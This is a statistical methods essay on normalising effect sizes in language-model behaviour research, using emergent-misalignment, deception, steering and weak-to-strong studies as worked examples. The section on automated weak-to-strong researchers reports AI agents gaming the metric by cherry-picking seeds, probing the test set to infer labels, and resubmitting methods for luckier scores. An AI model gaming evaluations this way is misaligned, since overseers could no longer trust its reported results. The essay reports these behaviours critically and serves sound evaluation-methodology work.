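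Researchers still disagree about whether to use normalised gain. Coletta and Steinert (2020) defended it in *Why normalized gain should continue to be used*. In the same year, Burkholder, Walsh and Holmes (2020), in *Examination of quantitative methods for analyzing data from concept inventories*, described a field starting to adopt Cohen's d and regression instead. Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024), in *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used*, connected it to learning rates. In the simplest case, a student learns a fixed fraction of the remaining material each week, so the normalised gain depends only on that fraction and the length of the course.

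The physicists cannot vary what students know at the start while keeping everything else about them the same. A class that starts at 60% differs from one that starts at 30% in many other ways, any of which might affect how much it learns. Comparisons between language models have the same problem.

### Moving the baseline within one model

With a language model, however, a researcher can change the baseline without changing the model. They could add a line to the system prompt that makes the model a little warmer or blunter, or put a few flattering replies in the conversation before the question. They then measure the rate of flattery at each baseline, with and without the sentence under study, and check which scale gives the same effect size at every baseline.

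The candidates make quite different predictions. Suppose the sentence raises flattery from 10% to 46%, as in model A, and the researcher then moves that model's baseline to 30%, 50% and 90%:

| What stays constant | Treated rate from 30% | From 50% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw effect of 36 points | 66% | 86% | impossible |
| Percentage change of 360% | impossible | impossible | impossible |
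| N of 0.40 | 58% | 70% | 94% |
| Odds ratio of 7.7 | 77% | 88% | 98.6% |
| Shift of 1.18 standard deviations | 74% | 88% | 99.3% |

At a baseline of 50%, a few hundred runs per condition would easily distinguish a constant N from a constant odds ratio. They would not distinguish the odds ratio from the raw effect, so the researcher also needs at least one baseline near the ceiling. The last two rows are almost impossible to tell apart, but it hardly matters which is right.

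It is important to move the baseline in several unrelated ways. A request to be blunt, for example, might directly cancel the added sentence, and the result would then reflect that conflict more than the scale. Using several methods also tests whether a formula based only on p0 and p1 can work. If a warmer system prompt and a few flattering examples both bring the baseline to 50%, but the added sentence then raises flattery to 60% in one case and 85% in the other, no such formula can be right.

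Odds ratios don't average over prompts, so the researcher should also calculate them for each prompt separately, from repeated runs. Otherwise, an intervention that multiplies the odds by 4 on every prompt could appear to fail the test because the prompts differ.

Some of the necessary data already exist in the public transcripts from *Propensity Inference*, which varied its factors independently of each other. A researcher could take one model in one environment, treat the goal conflict as the intervention and use the instructions about independence to move the baseline. Järviniemi and colleagues ran a similar check, testing whether the effect of making misbehaviour futile depended on three other factors, and found nothing significant. But futility itself had little effect, so the other factors had little to change.

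They did not pursue such interactions further, partly because the estimates are so uncertain. In Harrell's trial, the estimated difference between the drug's effects in two types of heart attack had twice the standard error of the drug's average effect, so estimating the difference as precisely as the average would take about four times as many patients. Extra runs of a language model are much easier to get than extra patients. Even so, a scale on which the effect stays constant in one model may not work that way in another, so researchers would have to repeat the test in each model before using the scale to compare them.

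## A worked case: emergent misalignment in eight models

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow fine-tuning task to unrelated prompts. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it.

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to measure emergent misalignment. They published baseline rates, raw effects and normalised effects for eight models and eight behaviours, so readers can check how dividing by the headroom changes real results.

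### How EMERGE works

The eight models have open weights and between 4 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code, bad medical answers and incorrect financial advice, which produced 104 fine-tuned models. They tested these and the originals on 3,202 prompts from existing benchmarks, about 400 for each behaviour.

If a model is trained to give bad financial advice, giving more of it isn't emergent misalignment, so the researchers removed test prompts that shared a subject with the training data. They dropped a behaviour from a comparison if fewer than 100 prompts remained. For the two datasets that train a model to hallucinate or to flatter the user, they also left out the trained behaviour.

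Two judge models, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini, scored every answer. For each judge, the researchers calculated the share of coherent answers that were misaligned, both before and after fine-tuning. They then calculated the one-sided form of N by dividing the change in this share by the largest increase possible from the baseline, and averaged the two judges' values.

They also trained a benign control for each of the 104 fine-tuned models. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the control saw the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. These controls are necessary because harmless training can also have side effects. One example comes from *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a critique of misalignment research that shares three authors with EMERGE. After a small Llama model was fine-tuned on unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture, 5.9% of its coherent answers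 to unrelated questions were misaligned.

### Deception on three scales

Normalising matters most for deception, which has by far the highest baselines. They run from 40% to 70%. (The paper's text gives the lower end as 46%, but its table of baselines has two Gemma 3 models at 40% and 41%.)

The rates are so high because the deception prompts come from MASK, a benchmark designed to pressure models into stating falsehoods (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *The MASK Benchmark*). Ten well-known models from that period lied on 27% to 63% of its examples. EMERGE's baselines therefore show how often models deceive under pressure, which may be very different from how often they deceive in ordinary conversation.

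The table gives each model's average over the 13 datasets. The odds ratios are rough values calculated from the first two columns.

| Model | Baseline rate | Raw effect (points) | N | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 57.8% | 27.3 | 0.641 | 4.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.1% | 35.3 | 0.587 | 4.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.7% | 34.5 | 0.583 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.0% | 23.7 | 0.446 | 2.7 |
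| Gemma-4-31B | 70.3% | 12.3 | 0.425 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4% | 17.8 | 0.408 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.2% | 14.1 | 0.334 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.3% | 0.2 | 0.005 | 1.0 |

(Dividing the raw effect by the headroom gives slightly different values of N, because the published ones average 13 separate ratios, each from a slightly different set of prompts.)

Gemma-3-12B has the largest raw effect, but Ministral-3-14B leads after normalising. Ministral gained 27 of a possible 42 points, and Gemma-3-12B gained 35 of a possible 60. Gemma-4-31B rises from seventh to fifth because it gained 12 points out of a possible total of less than 30, the smallest headroom in the study. Ranked by odds ratio, Gemma-3-12B is first again and Gemma-4-31B is sixth.

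Some of these comparisons don't depend on the scale. Gemma-3-12B's average rate rose from 40.1% to 75.4%, a range that contains those of Llama, the three Qwen models and (only just) Gemma-3-4B. Fine-tuning therefore affected it more than those five on any scale that keeps the average rates in order. Ministral's range, 57.8% to 85.1%, contains Gemma-4-31B's, so the same holds for that pair. But the ranges of Ministral and Gemma-3-12B only partly overlap, so either can show the larger effect depending on the scale. The same is true of Gemma-4-31B and each of the two Qwen models it overtakes.

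### Models keep their order, behaviours do not

For most other behaviours, normalising changes little. Baselines for anti-human sentiment are between 0% and 0.6%, so the headroom, which is the divisor, is almost exactly 1. The largest adjustment raises Gemma-3-4B's effect from 0.253 to 0.254.

Outside deception, only one change in ranking involves effects clearly above zero. Gemma-3-4B overtakes Qwen3-32B on hallucination, with an N of 0.271 against 0.262. This change is doubtful because the paper's confidence intervals put Qwen3-32B slightly ahead (0.297 to 0.330, against 0.276 to 0.325 for Gemma-3-4B), and neither interval contains either published figure.

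The overall ranking does not change. In the next table, the first column of numbers is the plain average of each model's eight raw effects, and the second is the normalised aggregate that the paper uses to rank the models. The last two columns show side effects of the fine-tuning.

| Model | Average raw effect (points) | Aggregate N | Change in coherent answers (points) | Change in capability (points) |
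|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 45.1 | 0.565 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.6 | 0.306 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.3 | 0.236 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15.9 | 0.220 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.3 | 0.217 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.9 | 0.197 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.6 | 0.079 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | less than 0.1 | 0.001 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Normalising has a much bigger influence on which behaviour seems to change most. These are averages over the eight models:

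| Behaviour | Baseline rate | Raw effect (points) | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.1% | 23.2 | 0.23 |
| Discrimination | 9% | 21.1 | 0.24 |
| Abusive content | 1% | 21.1 | 0.21 |
| Deception | 54% | 20.7 | 0.43 |
| Hallucination | 29% | 19.0 | 0.27 |
| Dangerous content | 6% | 16.1 | 0.17 |
| Sycophancy | 23% | 10.7 | 0.14 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | 6% | 4.7 | 0.05 |

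Deception ranks fourth when effects are measured in percentage points, very close to the three behaviours above it, but first by a wide margin after normalising. Domingues and colleagues report that deception has the largest normalised shift in nine of the 13 datasets. They warn that the deception figures reflect limited headroom and shouldn't be read as rises from near zero. A reader who skips that warning could conclude that bad fine-tuning mainly makes models deceptive, when it adds about as many abusive answers per hundred prompts as deceptive ones.

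The same caution applies to another of their findings. Many studies measure emergent misalignment with a single rate from eight open-ended questions, and Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, and deception was the largest difference in 63% of those cases. But dividing by the headroom roughly doubles differences in deception and leaves differences in anti-human sentiment almost unchanged, which makes deception more likely to be counted as the largest difference.

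The paper does repeat a related analysis on raw effects. This analysis estimates how many independent patterns the eight behaviours follow, from 1 if they all rise and fall together to 8 if they are unrelated. The estimate was 1.63 with normalised effects and 1.67 with raw ones, so normalisation does not explain the finding that the behaviours mostly move together.

### Controls that became less deceptive

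The benign controls had an average N of −0.023, compared with 0.233 for the models trained on bad answers. But the controls averaged −0.114 on deception, so training on good answers seems to have made the models somewhat less deceptive.

The size of that fall is hard to interpret because EMERGE divides it by the room above the baseline. For Gemma-4-31B, an N of −0.114 would mean a fall of 3.4 percentage points, or 5% of its deceptive answers. For Gemma-3-12B, the same N would mean a fall of 6.8 points, or 17%. The two-sided form would report the 5% and 17%.

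The paper subtracts the controls' value from that of the misaligned models, 0.429 − (−0.114), and reports a difference of 0.543. This is a share of the headroom that the original models had. But the control is arguably the better baseline, since for most datasets it differs from the misaligned model mainly in the answers it was trained on. Dividing the survival ratios gives the effect measured from there:

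N = 1 − (1 − 0.429)/(1 + 0.114) = 0.49

The formula is exact for a single model but approximate for these averages. Even so, the gap is large, which is good evidence that the bad answers themselves caused most of the rise in deception.

The secure-code control for Ministral-3-14B reached an aggregate N of 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. The secure and insecure code datasets share fewer than 5% of their prompts, so this control is a weaker match than the others. Domingues and colleagues treat the result as a possible confound.

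### Answers missing from the rates

Both rates exclude incoherent answers, and fine-tuning produced many of them. Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points on average. If the lost answers would mostly have been honest, the remaining answers make the model look more deceptive than it is.

The way incoherent answers are counted could change the result considerably. For a rough calculation, suppose that all of Qwen3-8B's answers to the deception prompts were coherent before fine-tuning and 26.5% were incoherent afterwards. The published N of 0.41 is based on the treated rate among coherent answers, which is 74.2%. Counting every incoherent answer as honest would lower the treated rate to 54.5%, just below the baseline of 56.4%. Counting every one as deceptive would raise it to 81%, for an N of 0.57. Neither extreme is likely.

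Domingues and colleagues recalculated every effect using only prompts for which both the original and the fine-tuned model had a scored answer. The results correlated perfectly with the published ones across 752 combinations of model, dataset and behaviour. This is good evidence that the pattern was not created by differences in which prompts had scored answers. But the check cannot show how a model would have answered if it had stayed coherent, and a correlation would not detect an error that inflated every effect by the same proportion. The researchers also caution that the coherent answers may be a skewed subset.

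### Lost ability and failed training

Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable, and a model that has forgotten a fact may look as if it is lying about it. In MASK, Ren and colleagues therefore also ask about the fact without pressuring the model to lie, and they count an answer as a lie only if it contradicts the model's answer to this neutral question. EMERGE compares the answer with the truth instead, so it can count ignorance as deception.

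Half of EMERGE's deception prompts state the relevant fact, however, so forgetting cannot explain a false answer to them. The average N was 0.40 on those prompts and 0.45 on the ones that rely on the model's own knowledge. Lost knowledge therefore probably explains only a small part of the shift.

The researchers also ran three tests of general ability and flagged any model whose average score fell by more than five points. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points, and the researchers warn that part of its top ranking may reflect this loss. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points but showed only a moderate shift in behaviour. Across all the fine-tuned models, larger losses of ability were only weakly associated with larger increases in deception (the correlation between the change in ability and the change in deception was −0.16).

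The models at the bottom of the ranking have the opposite problem, because fine-tuning may barely have worked on them. The datasets that train hallucination and sycophancy can test this, because a model should at least learn the behaviour it is trained on. Ministral did, with an N of 0.995 for hallucination and 0.675 for sycophancy. Gemma-4-31B reached only 0.010 and 0.053, and Qwen3.8-27B stayed at zero on both. These values are rough because they come from 23 and 71 prompts.

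Domingues and colleagues suggest a technical reason for Qwen3.8-27B's aggregate N of 0.001. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In this model, the added weights reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers. The low score is therefore weak evidence that the model resists emergent misalignment. Normalisation can't correct for this limited reach, because dividing by the headroom adjusts only for where a model starts.

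Gemma-4-31B is a stranger case. Its deception rate rose by 12.3 points, although none of its other behaviours rose by more than 6.6.

### One training run each

A number called the seed determines the random choices in fine-tuning, such as the order of the examples. EMERGE uses one seed throughout. Its confidence intervals come from resampling the test prompts, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if the researchers retrained the models with different seeds.

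The variation between seeds can be large. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code with two seeds each, and rated the resulting models' alignment on a ten-point scale. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the secure and insecure versions was 0.99 points with one seed (not statistically significant) and 2.06 with the other. Only two of the 12 models had a significant gap with both seeds, and even for one of those, Qwen3-235B, the gap was 19% larger with the second seed.

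The four models in the middle of EMERGE's ranking have aggregate values between 0.197 and 0.236, a difference of 20%. Averaging over 13 datasets should cancel some of the variation between training runs, but perhaps not enough to establish the order of these four. Ministral's lead over Llama (0.565 to 0.306) looks much more reliable. The ranking also doesn't depend heavily on any one dataset, since leaving out each in turn gave rankings that correlated with the original at 0.905 or higher.

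The stability of emergent misalignment is also in some doubt. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples initially seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment may partly reflect artefacts of the datasets and evaluation methods.

### Who decides what counts as deception?

Domingues and colleagues compared their judges with a human annotator using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Each judge averaged about 0.6 over the eight behaviours. For deception, kappa was 0.44 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. These figures are very uncertain because there were only about 22 answers per behaviour, and the interval for GPT-4.1-mini runs from 0.09 to 0.64.

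The judges agree with each other much better, with an average kappa of 0.80, and they put the eight models in the same order. Their lowest agreement was 0.61 for sycophancy, followed by 0.69 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, so their agreement on deception must have been at least 0.69. They may therefore share some mistakes about deception, which averaging their results would not remove. But the human-labelled set was chosen to include many difficult answers, and a single annotator can be wrong too. Judge errors matter especially for N because they can change both the measured rates and the highest rate a model could reach.

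The choice of threshold is less of a worry here because EMERGE averages over the probabilities a judge assigns to each possible score. This avoids most of the problem caused by scores that fall exactly on the threshold, which are common because judges tend to give round numbers. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned. In another of their examples, EMERGE's method gave 32.7% whether or not 30 counted, while using the judge's single most likely score gave either 26.9% or 42.0%.

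Domingues and colleagues also tried 15 combinations of thresholds for coherence and misalignment. Only the four models in the middle of the ranking changed places, and never by more than one rank.

A harder problem is that the prompts may not measure deception at all. Gupta and colleagues object that benchmarks like MASK rely on role-play, which makes it hard to tell deception from following instructions. A model that drafts a false press statement on request may just be doing what it was told. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this by leaving out obviously fictional scenarios, and they report that models acknowledged their lies when asked afterwards. But if the objection is right, much of the 40% to 70% baseline is obedience rather than deception. Each model's headroom on deception would then consist of the requests it had refused, and a high N would mean that fine-tuning had made the model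 more compliant.

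## Choosing the maximum

EMERGE divides each model's rise in deception by the distance to 100%, whether or not any intervention could make that model deceive on every prompt. A researcher who thinks some other maximum, M, is more realistic can use it instead:

N = (p1 − p0)/(M − p0)

The choice matters a great deal. Model A's rise from 10% to 46% gives an N of 0.40 if M is 100%, 0.60 if M is 70% and 0.90 if M is 50%. Researchers use at least six kinds of maximum:

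| Maximum | What an N of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Logical limit (1 for a rate) | Every case shows the behaviour |
| Reliability limit | The score is as high as noise in the measurement allows |
| Result of a reference intervention | The intervention works as well as the reference |
| Score of a teacher or stronger model | The model matches the teacher |
| Best score so far | The intervention matches the best known method |
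| Human performance | The model matches the people who took part |

The logical limit is the only one that researchers know without measuring anything. With most of the others, N can exceed 1.

### Perfect scores

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used the logical limit as the maximum in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. They scored each method by the share of "headroom closed", which is N with good behaviour as the outcome and a perfect score of 1 as the maximum. Averaged over several benchmarks, the best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the headroom.

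Both figures come from the same model, Qwen3.5-2B, but from different benchmarks. A perfect score may be achievable on one benchmark but not the other, so we can't conclude that sycophancy is nearly four times as hard to fix.

Chen and colleagues used a model only if its baseline on every benchmark was between 0.05 and 0.9. The upper limit leaves some room to improve. The lower limit excludes models that may score near zero because they lack an ability, which no alignment method could supply. But a model with a baseline of 0.5 may also lack the ability to handle some of the remaining items.

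### Items that never move

Suppose 20% of the items in a test can never show the behaviour, perhaps because the answer key is wrong or the model lacks a necessary skill. An intervention raises the rate of the behaviour from 70% to 75%. If the maximum is taken to be 100%, the intervention achieved 5 of a possible 30 points, or a sixth of the possible increase. But the rate could never have exceeded 80%, so it actually achieved 5 of a possible 10 points, or half.

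If s is the share of items that can never show the behaviour, the right maximum is 1 − s. Using 100% instead makes N depend on the baseline again. In each row of this table, the intervention covers half of the reachable room:

| Baseline rate | Treated rate | Share of the room up to 80% | Share of the room up to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 70% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.17 |

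Items that always show the behaviour don't cause this problem when measuring an increase, because the baseline already includes them, but they raise the floor when measuring a decrease.

A researcher can find immovable items by trying several strong interventions and seeing which items never change. This gives only a lower limit for M, since a stronger intervention might move a few more. The definition of "movable" should not depend on the intervention under test. In models F and G, the added sentence changed every borderline prompt that did not already show flattery. If only those prompts counted as room for change, N would be 1 for both models, and the same approach would give an N of 1 for almost any other intervention.

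Another way to estimate what is reachable is to sample many answers from the untreated model. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) trained a model without a stronger teacher and reported the share of headroom closed on each type of problem. To check whether a low starting score alone explained closing more headroom, it compared the weak type with another that started about as low. It also measured pass@K, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in K attempts. The trained model's ceiling stayed below the original model's pass@K, which suggests that training mostly made it better at finding answers it could already produce.

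The paper did not use pass@K to set the denominator, but a researcher could. Suppose a model solves 40% of problems on a single attempt and 70% at least once in 100 attempts. If self-training raises its single-attempt score to 55%, it has closed a quarter of the gap to 100% but half of the gap to 70%. However, pass@K keeps rising with K, so the result depends on how many attempts the researcher allows.

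### Cases the judge misses

A judge's mistakes also lower the highest rate that a researcher could observe. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the responses that show the behaviour and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Call these shares t and f. If the true rate is p, the judge reports

m = t·p + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p

A true rise from 20% to 60% has an N of 0.5, but the judge reports a rise from 22% to 56%, which gives 34/78, or 0.44. A true rise from 80% to 90% also has an N of 0.5, but the judge reports a rise from 73% to 81.5%, which gives 8.5/27, or 0.31. The intervention appears weaker in the model with the higher baseline only because of the judge's errors.

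Using 0.9 as the maximum removes the error. The formula for m gives the measured effect:

m1 − m0 = (t − f)(p1 − p0)

If every response showed the behaviour, the judge would report a rate of t. The room above the measured baseline is therefore

t − m0 = (t − f)(1 − p0)

Dividing the effect by the room cancels t − f and leaves the true N. In the two examples, 34/(90 − 22) and 8.5/(90 − 73) both equal 0.5.

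Dividing by the distance to 100% adds 1 − t (10 points here) to the denominator, even though the judge's reported rate cannot exceed t. Those points matter more at high baselines because the correct denominator is smaller there. It is 68 points in the first example and 17 in the second.

For a decrease, the floor is the judge's false-alarm rate, here 5%. If the true rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, N is −0.90. The rate measured by the judge falls from 6.7% to about 5.2%, which gives −0.23 with a floor of zero and −0.90 with a floor of 5%.

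The correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors before and after the intervention. This may be false if, for example, fine-tuning changes a model's style so that bad answers are harder to spot. The researcher also needs a good estimate of t, usually from responses that people have labelled. With 50 true cases, the standard error is about four percentage points. If the estimate were 86% or 94%, the rise from 80% to 90% would come out as 0.65 or 0.40. Few studies, EMERGE included, have enough labels for a precise correction.

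### The reliability limit

Some measurements are similarity scores, so there are no right and wrong labels to count. Researchers can instead check how consistent the measurement is. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained small language models to represent 627 sentences in a way that resembles people's brain scans for the same sentences. A perfect match would score 1, but scans from one half of the participants scored only about 0.54 against scans from the other half, so Rahbar used 0.54 as the maximum.

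Training raised the smallest model's score from 0.10 to 0.34, or 62% of the ceiling. When Rahbar repeated the training with the scans shuffled, so that they no longer matched the sentences, the score still reached 0.31. Matching the scans to the sentences therefore added only about 0.03, or 5% of the ceiling.

Measuring the gain as a share of the headroom (the distance from the starting score to the ceiling) does not solve the problem. The model gained 54% of the headroom with the real scans and 48% with the shuffled ones.

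The ceiling is misleading partly because this score can be well above zero even when there is no correspondence. Shuffled scans scored 0.20 against the real ones with no model involved. The ceiling also compares two sets of scans, so it includes a similar baseline. Rahbar concludes that a percentage of the ceiling is not a percentage of the attainable signal, and recommends reporting raw scores alongside a shuffled control. EMERGE's benign controls serve a similar purpose.

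### Reference interventions

Some outcomes have no maximum. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. This difference can grow without limit, so the paper compared a steering vector with a reference intervention.

Each prompt contained ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. In a shuffled version, the answers were swapped among the examples, so "dog" might be paired with "gato". The researchers added a steering vector at one layer to restore the right answer. They also copied the activations at the prompt's last token from the correct version into the shuffled one, at that layer and every later layer, and used this as the reference. The reference made the model choose the right answer on all 64 test prompts.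 The normalised effect is the average change from the steering vector divided by the average change from the reference.

| | Qwen (present to past tense) | Llama (English to Spanish) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the reference (nats) | 4.41 | 2.64 |
| Effect of the steering vector (nats) | 2.40 | 2.18 |
| Normalised effect | 0.54 | 0.82 |

(A nat is a unit of the natural logarithm. One nat multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 2.7. The steering effects in nats are calculated from the other two rows.)

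The steering vector had a larger raw effect in Qwen than in Llama, but a larger normalised effect in Llama. Normalising reverses the order whenever the model with the larger raw effect also has a larger reference effect, and the references differ by a greater factor than the raw effects. The steering effect was 1.10 times as large in Qwen as in Llama, but the reference effect was 1.67 times as large. We can't tell from the ratio alone whether the steering vector was unusually weak in Qwen or the reference unusually strong. The two models also performed different tasks, so this is not a controlled comparison between them.

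The same can happen with rates. Suppose a researcher normalises the effect of the flattery sentence by the effect of a blunt instruction to praise everything the user writes:

| Model | Baseline rate | With the sentence | With the blunt instruction | N with 100% as the maximum | N with the instruction as the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 46% | 55% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| B | 50% | 70% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
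| C | 90% | 94% | 98% | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Model A now seems twice as sensitive to the sentence as model B because A resists the blunt instruction. With the logical limit, the denominator also differs between models, but it depends only on the baseline, whereas with a reference intervention it also depends on each model's response to a second intervention. A reference intervention is useful for questions such as "how much of the effect of a direct instruction does this hint achieve?", but less useful for asking which model the hint affects most.

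Shih and colleagues note that their normalised effect could exceed 1, because the reference is not an upper limit. The measure also compares only the size of the effects, not how they come about. In Qwen, copying the correct activations at just the layer where they had added the steering vector produced about 1% of the reference effect, so the vector did not work by recreating those activations. Three other directions of the same size did slightly better than the steering vector, with values from 0.61 to 0.67, although one came from a different task.

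An average can also match the reference while the individual cases do not. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) discusses this for contaminated benchmarks, where a model scores too high because it saw the test questions in training. Some methods try to bring its scores back to those of a clean model. If a method leaves half of the questions too high and pushes the other half equally far below the clean model, the average gap is zero but no question is back to normal. Likewise, two interventions could cause the same amount of flattery overall but on different prompts. A researcher who wants to claim that an intervention reproduces the reference should compare the two prompt by prompt.

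### A teacher as the maximum

*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) used a teacher's success rate as the maximum. The teacher was a vision-language model that moved a simulated robot arm to a target and could look up lessons from its own past attempts. The student was a fine-tuned copy of the same model without access to those lessons. Tu measured how much the student improved when given access to them, first on this task and then on a harder one with two arms.

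| | Reaching task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Student without the lessons | 15% | 14% |
| Student with the lessons | 49% | 20% |
| Teacher | 49.3% | 28.0% |
| Share of the gap to the teacher | 34.0 of 34.3 points, or 99% | 6 of 14 points, or 43% |
| Share of the room up to 100% | 34 of 85 points, or 40% | 6 of 86 points, or 7% |

There is a good argument for using the teacher's success rate as the maximum here. The harder task was also hard for the teacher, and it seems unfair to judge the teacher's lessons by a success rate that the teacher itself could not reach.

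But the 43% is weak evidence that the lessons helped on the harder task, because the raw gain of six points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −4.5 to +16.4). Dividing by 14 gives an interval of −0.32 to 1.17, which still includes zero, even before allowing for uncertainty in the teacher's own score. The conditions also differed, since both arms moved for the teacher but one was frozen for the student.

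The 99% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the teacher was the original model with lessons of its own. In a later test, the original model reached 48% with the lessons and no fine-tuning. The ratio is therefore mostly evidence that two very similar systems perform alike.

A teacher's score is not an upper limit either. Tu gave the same lessons to three other fine-tuned versions of the model, which started at 19% to 26% and rose to 53% or 55%. Their normalised effects are between 1.15 and 1.19. The excess over 1 may well be due to chance, because each version had only 100 attempts.

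### Performance gap recovered

The best-known measure of this type in AI safety is performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced in December 2023. To study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, they used a small model in place of the human supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that PGR requires three scores. The weak score comes from a small model trained on correct labels. The weak-to-strong score comes from a large model trained on the small model's labels, including the wrong ones. The strong ceiling comes from a large model trained on correct labels.

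PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak)/(strong ceiling − weak)

If the three scores are 60%, 75% and 80%, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. The baseline is the supervisor's score, not the student's own score before training, so a student that improves a lot but only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero. PGR is negative if the student scores lower than the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found this in 11 of 19 tests with corrupted images.

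The main criticism of PGR is that its ceiling may be too low. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. On questions that the small supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Some of these answers may have been luck, but students seem to learn things from a weak supervisor that the ceiling model has not learned. The paper therefore proposes a higher ceiling, which counts every question that either the ceiling model or the supervisor gets right.

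| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training | 82.5% |
| Old ceiling | 86.3% |
| New ceiling | 89.2% |

These averages give a PGR of 3.3/7.1, or 46%, with the old ceiling and 3.3/10, or 33%, with the new one. But the new ceiling may be too high. To reach it, a student would have to choose correctly between the two models' answers on every question where they disagree.

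Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show mathematically that a student can beat the old ceiling with some learning methods. Suppose a method shrinks every prediction by 10% to avoid overfitting. With correct labels, its predictions are 10% too low. If a weak supervisor's labels are all 10% too high, the two errors nearly cancel, leaving predictions only 1% too low. For another class of methods, which project the labels onto a fixed set of possible functions without shrinking them, correct labels always do at least as well as a weak supervisor's.

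In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues recently had nine AI agents try to raise PGR on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, and the best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data.

A PGR near 1 shows only that the student scored as well as the ceiling model, which it can do in several ways without learning from the supervisor. On the mathematics data, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in PGR.

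The researchers also tried one of the top methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Anthropic's production training system with a much larger model. It improved the score by half a percentage point, which is within the noise. They suspect they failed to extract a strong enough signal from the larger model. A PGR is measured on one pair of models and one dataset, so a high value does not guarantee a large gain elsewhere.

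### Best scores and human scores

Using the best score so far as the maximum has the advantage that a method has already reached it. The agents that Chen and colleagues used proposed 221 methods against sycophancy, and the best closed 26% of the headroom. A method that closed 13% would therefore score 50%. But if a later method closes 52%, that score falls to 25%, even though the method's effect hasn't changed.

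The best of many noisy scores is also partly due to luck, and luck inflates it more as the number of attempts grows. The agents made only 44 attempts on reward hacking, so the two records are not equally inflated. The monitoring system caught some agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. A researcher who wants to use a record as the maximum should rerun the winning method on new data and use that result.

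Using human performance as the maximum has a similar problem, because it depends on which people took part and how long they had. Two of the researchers in the study by Wen and colleagues spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 before the agents started on the same problem. If their result were the maximum, the agents' score would be 4.2. The 28 researchers in the study by Chen and colleagues had up to eight hours for each idea and could not improve it after seeing the result. Both are reasonable comparisons, but neither shows the best that people can do.

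### Fixing the reference in advance

A researcher who chooses among the many possible maximums after seeing the results can make an effect look large or small. The accuracies in *Great Models Think Alike* give PGRs of 46% or 33%, depending on the ceiling. For the same training runs, the gain measured from the student's own starting score is 66% of the distance to the old ceiling, or 30% of the distance to 100%.

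Tu registered its hypotheses and main tests before training, but added the comparison with the teacher's score after the raw results were known, and labels it post hoc. The 99% uses the later of two estimates of the teacher's success rate on the reaching task, 49.3%. The registered plan used the earlier estimate, 51.7%, which would give 93%. The difference is small here, but the choice of estimate would matter much more if the student had started close to the teacher.

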